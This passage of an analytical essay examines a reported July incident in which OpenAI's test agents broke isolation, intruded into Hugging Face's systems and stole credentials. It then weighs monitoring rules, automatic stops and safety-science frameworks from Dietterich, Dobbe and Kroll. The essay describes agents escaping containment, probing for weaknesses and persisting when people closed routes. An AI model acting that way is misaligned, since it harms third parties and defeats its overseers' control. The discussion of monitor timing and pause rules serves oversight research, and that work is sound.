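Even a well-prepared team may respond too late. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion that took place over a weekend, or about 350 an hour if they were spread evenly over 48 hours.

Under its new procedures, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At the pace of the July intrusion, agents could take about 350 more actions in that hour. The rule is still a clear improvement on June, because the activity now stops unless someone can show that it is harmless.

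Speed was not the main difficulty in July, however. OpenAI had six weeks between the first internal sighting and the restart, and the agents took about three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what this attack looked like, and the next one may look different.

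Faster failures need an automatic stop. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations if staff do not answer an alert quickly. This makes sense for tests, since stopping one too often only wastes time and computing power. Automatic stops are riskier for a service people depend on, as AWS found when an automatic safeguard removed healthy equipment. When stopping is itself dangerous, a company has to rely more on limiting what agents can do. It could also use AI responders that act as fast as the agents, provided the responders do not share the agents' faults.

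### Societal resilience to AI

A developer's precautions don't cover models that other people build, steal or strip of their safeguards. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that society must also prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread, just as countries build flood defences while trying to cut emissions. Controls on the models themselves will never prevent every harmful use, because advanced AI is becoming cheaper to develop and many of its capabilities have both good and bad uses.

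The essay divides preparation into avoidance, defence and remedy. If an AI system can write convincing emails that trick people into revealing their passwords, governments can make the fraud riskier by enforcing the law (avoidance), email companies can improve their filters (defence), and insurers can compensate victims (remedy). None of these measures requires controlling the model.

The July incident provides some evidence for this approach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had replaced at least two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. OpenAI could also compare its own findings with Hugging Face's public disclosure. But Hugging Face is a technology company with capable security staff, and a small hospital or town council might not have noticed the intrusion.

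The essay's example of cars is less reassuring than it may seem, because cars had been common for decades before road deaths began to fall around 1970, and the essay accepts that AI is spreading unusually fast. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving then brought deaths down even as the number of vehicles grew. Most of the essay's examples are defences against harms that people can already describe. In Woods's terms, they make society more robust, but they add graceful extensibility only if the same people and money can shift to a threat nobody had planned for. Remedy also can't help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to provide it.

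Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of AI models, starts from the technology instead. *Creating Resilience in AI*, its paper, calls for society to invest in understanding why AI goes wrong, the technical means to fix it, and a culture that expects people to remain in control. Filters and insurance can reduce the harm from a model nobody understands, but they can't repair the model.

### What other safety traditions recommend

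*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies another part of safety science to AI: research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. Their staff look for new kinds of failure, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They also seek several explanations for anything odd, watch operations closely, practise improvising, and let anyone with a concern halt the work.

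Dietterich's most useful advice is to avoid deploying AI where the organisation around it cannot be reliable. His example is face recognition used by South Wales police, which found 234 wanted people at 15 deployments but raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff at a public event could check each match carefully, but an officer with a body camera could not do so while facing someone who may be armed. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot investigate its agents' alerts should run fewer agents.

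Dietterich also proposed that AI systems watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. That would give the AI considerable authority, so the team would first need good evidence that it shared their goals. His short paper covers errors in software and human organisations and does not address that problem. His suggestion to combine diverse models also needs updating after Vaid's experiments, because models that see each other's work may stop being independent.

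Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Leveson's methods instead. He sets out four conditions for controlling a process, and they help to locate what went wrong at OpenAI in early July:

| Condition | OpenAI as the controller of its agents |
|---|---|
| Goal: the controller knows what it must prevent | The agents were supposed to stay isolated |
| Action: the controller can affect the process | Staff could stop evaluations and take services offline |
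| Observability: the controller can tell what state the process is in | Several teams had seen warning signs, but the leaders of the July response did not have them all |
| Model: the controller understands how the process behaves | The company fixed known weaknesses, and the agents found others |

On this reading, OpenAI had the means to act but did not fully know what its agents were doing or would do next. Dobbe also recommends letting operators act in small steps and see mistakes while they can still reverse them. A gradual restart on 7 July would have followed that advice.

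Dobbe admits that building safety constraints into a learned model is notoriously hard, and wrote in 2022 that no workable method existed at scale. He therefore wants safeguards outside the model, designed on the assumption that it will fail. These safeguards reduce the need for perfect alignment, but the agent's goals still matter. Under the fourth condition, people need a fair idea of what an agent will try in order to control it, and hazard analysis cannot give them that if nobody understands the agent's goals.

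The most recent of these works is also the most critical of AI safety research. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, take their title from Ralph Nader's book on dangerous cars and from a common measure of a model's accuracy. They list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn from disasters:

- They misjudge risks, often by ignoring how parts interact.
- They reward growth and speed over safety.
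- They work in a permanent rush.
- They discourage bad news.
- They assume that safe components make a safe system.
- They leave operators or users to take the blame.

Several of these fit the reports about OpenAI, especially the rush and the unwelcome warnings. Kroll and colleagues doubt that appointing an official critic is enough, because critics also need independence, information and influence over decisions. They prefer commitments leaders make in advance. Some software companies, for example, agree on how much downtime a service may have, and delay new features if it exceeds the limit. An AI developer could similarly decide that after a set number of unexplained escapes from a test environment, it will stop all such tests. OpenAI's rule to pause after 30 minutes of doubt is such a commitment, though its value depends on whether managers follow it when a release is late.

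Kroll and colleagues treat alignment as a property of a component, and consider such properties necessary for responsible design but not enough to make a whole system safe. The July incident supports this view, since better-aligned agents would have been less likely to attack anyone, but a better-organised company could have stopped even the agents it had.

Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself and from hypothetical future systems. They reasonably worry that such questions draw attention away from the harm AI already does. But OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses, shared what they found and kept going when people closed a route. A reactor or a fuel tank does not do that, so the analysis should cover the agents' goals as well as the company's incentives. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether STAMP, Leveson's accident model, can apply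 to systems that learn from examples instead of following a written specification. They want failures to be survivable, which is a good aim for most uses of AI, but that aim gives developers no way to tell beforehand which failures will be survivable.
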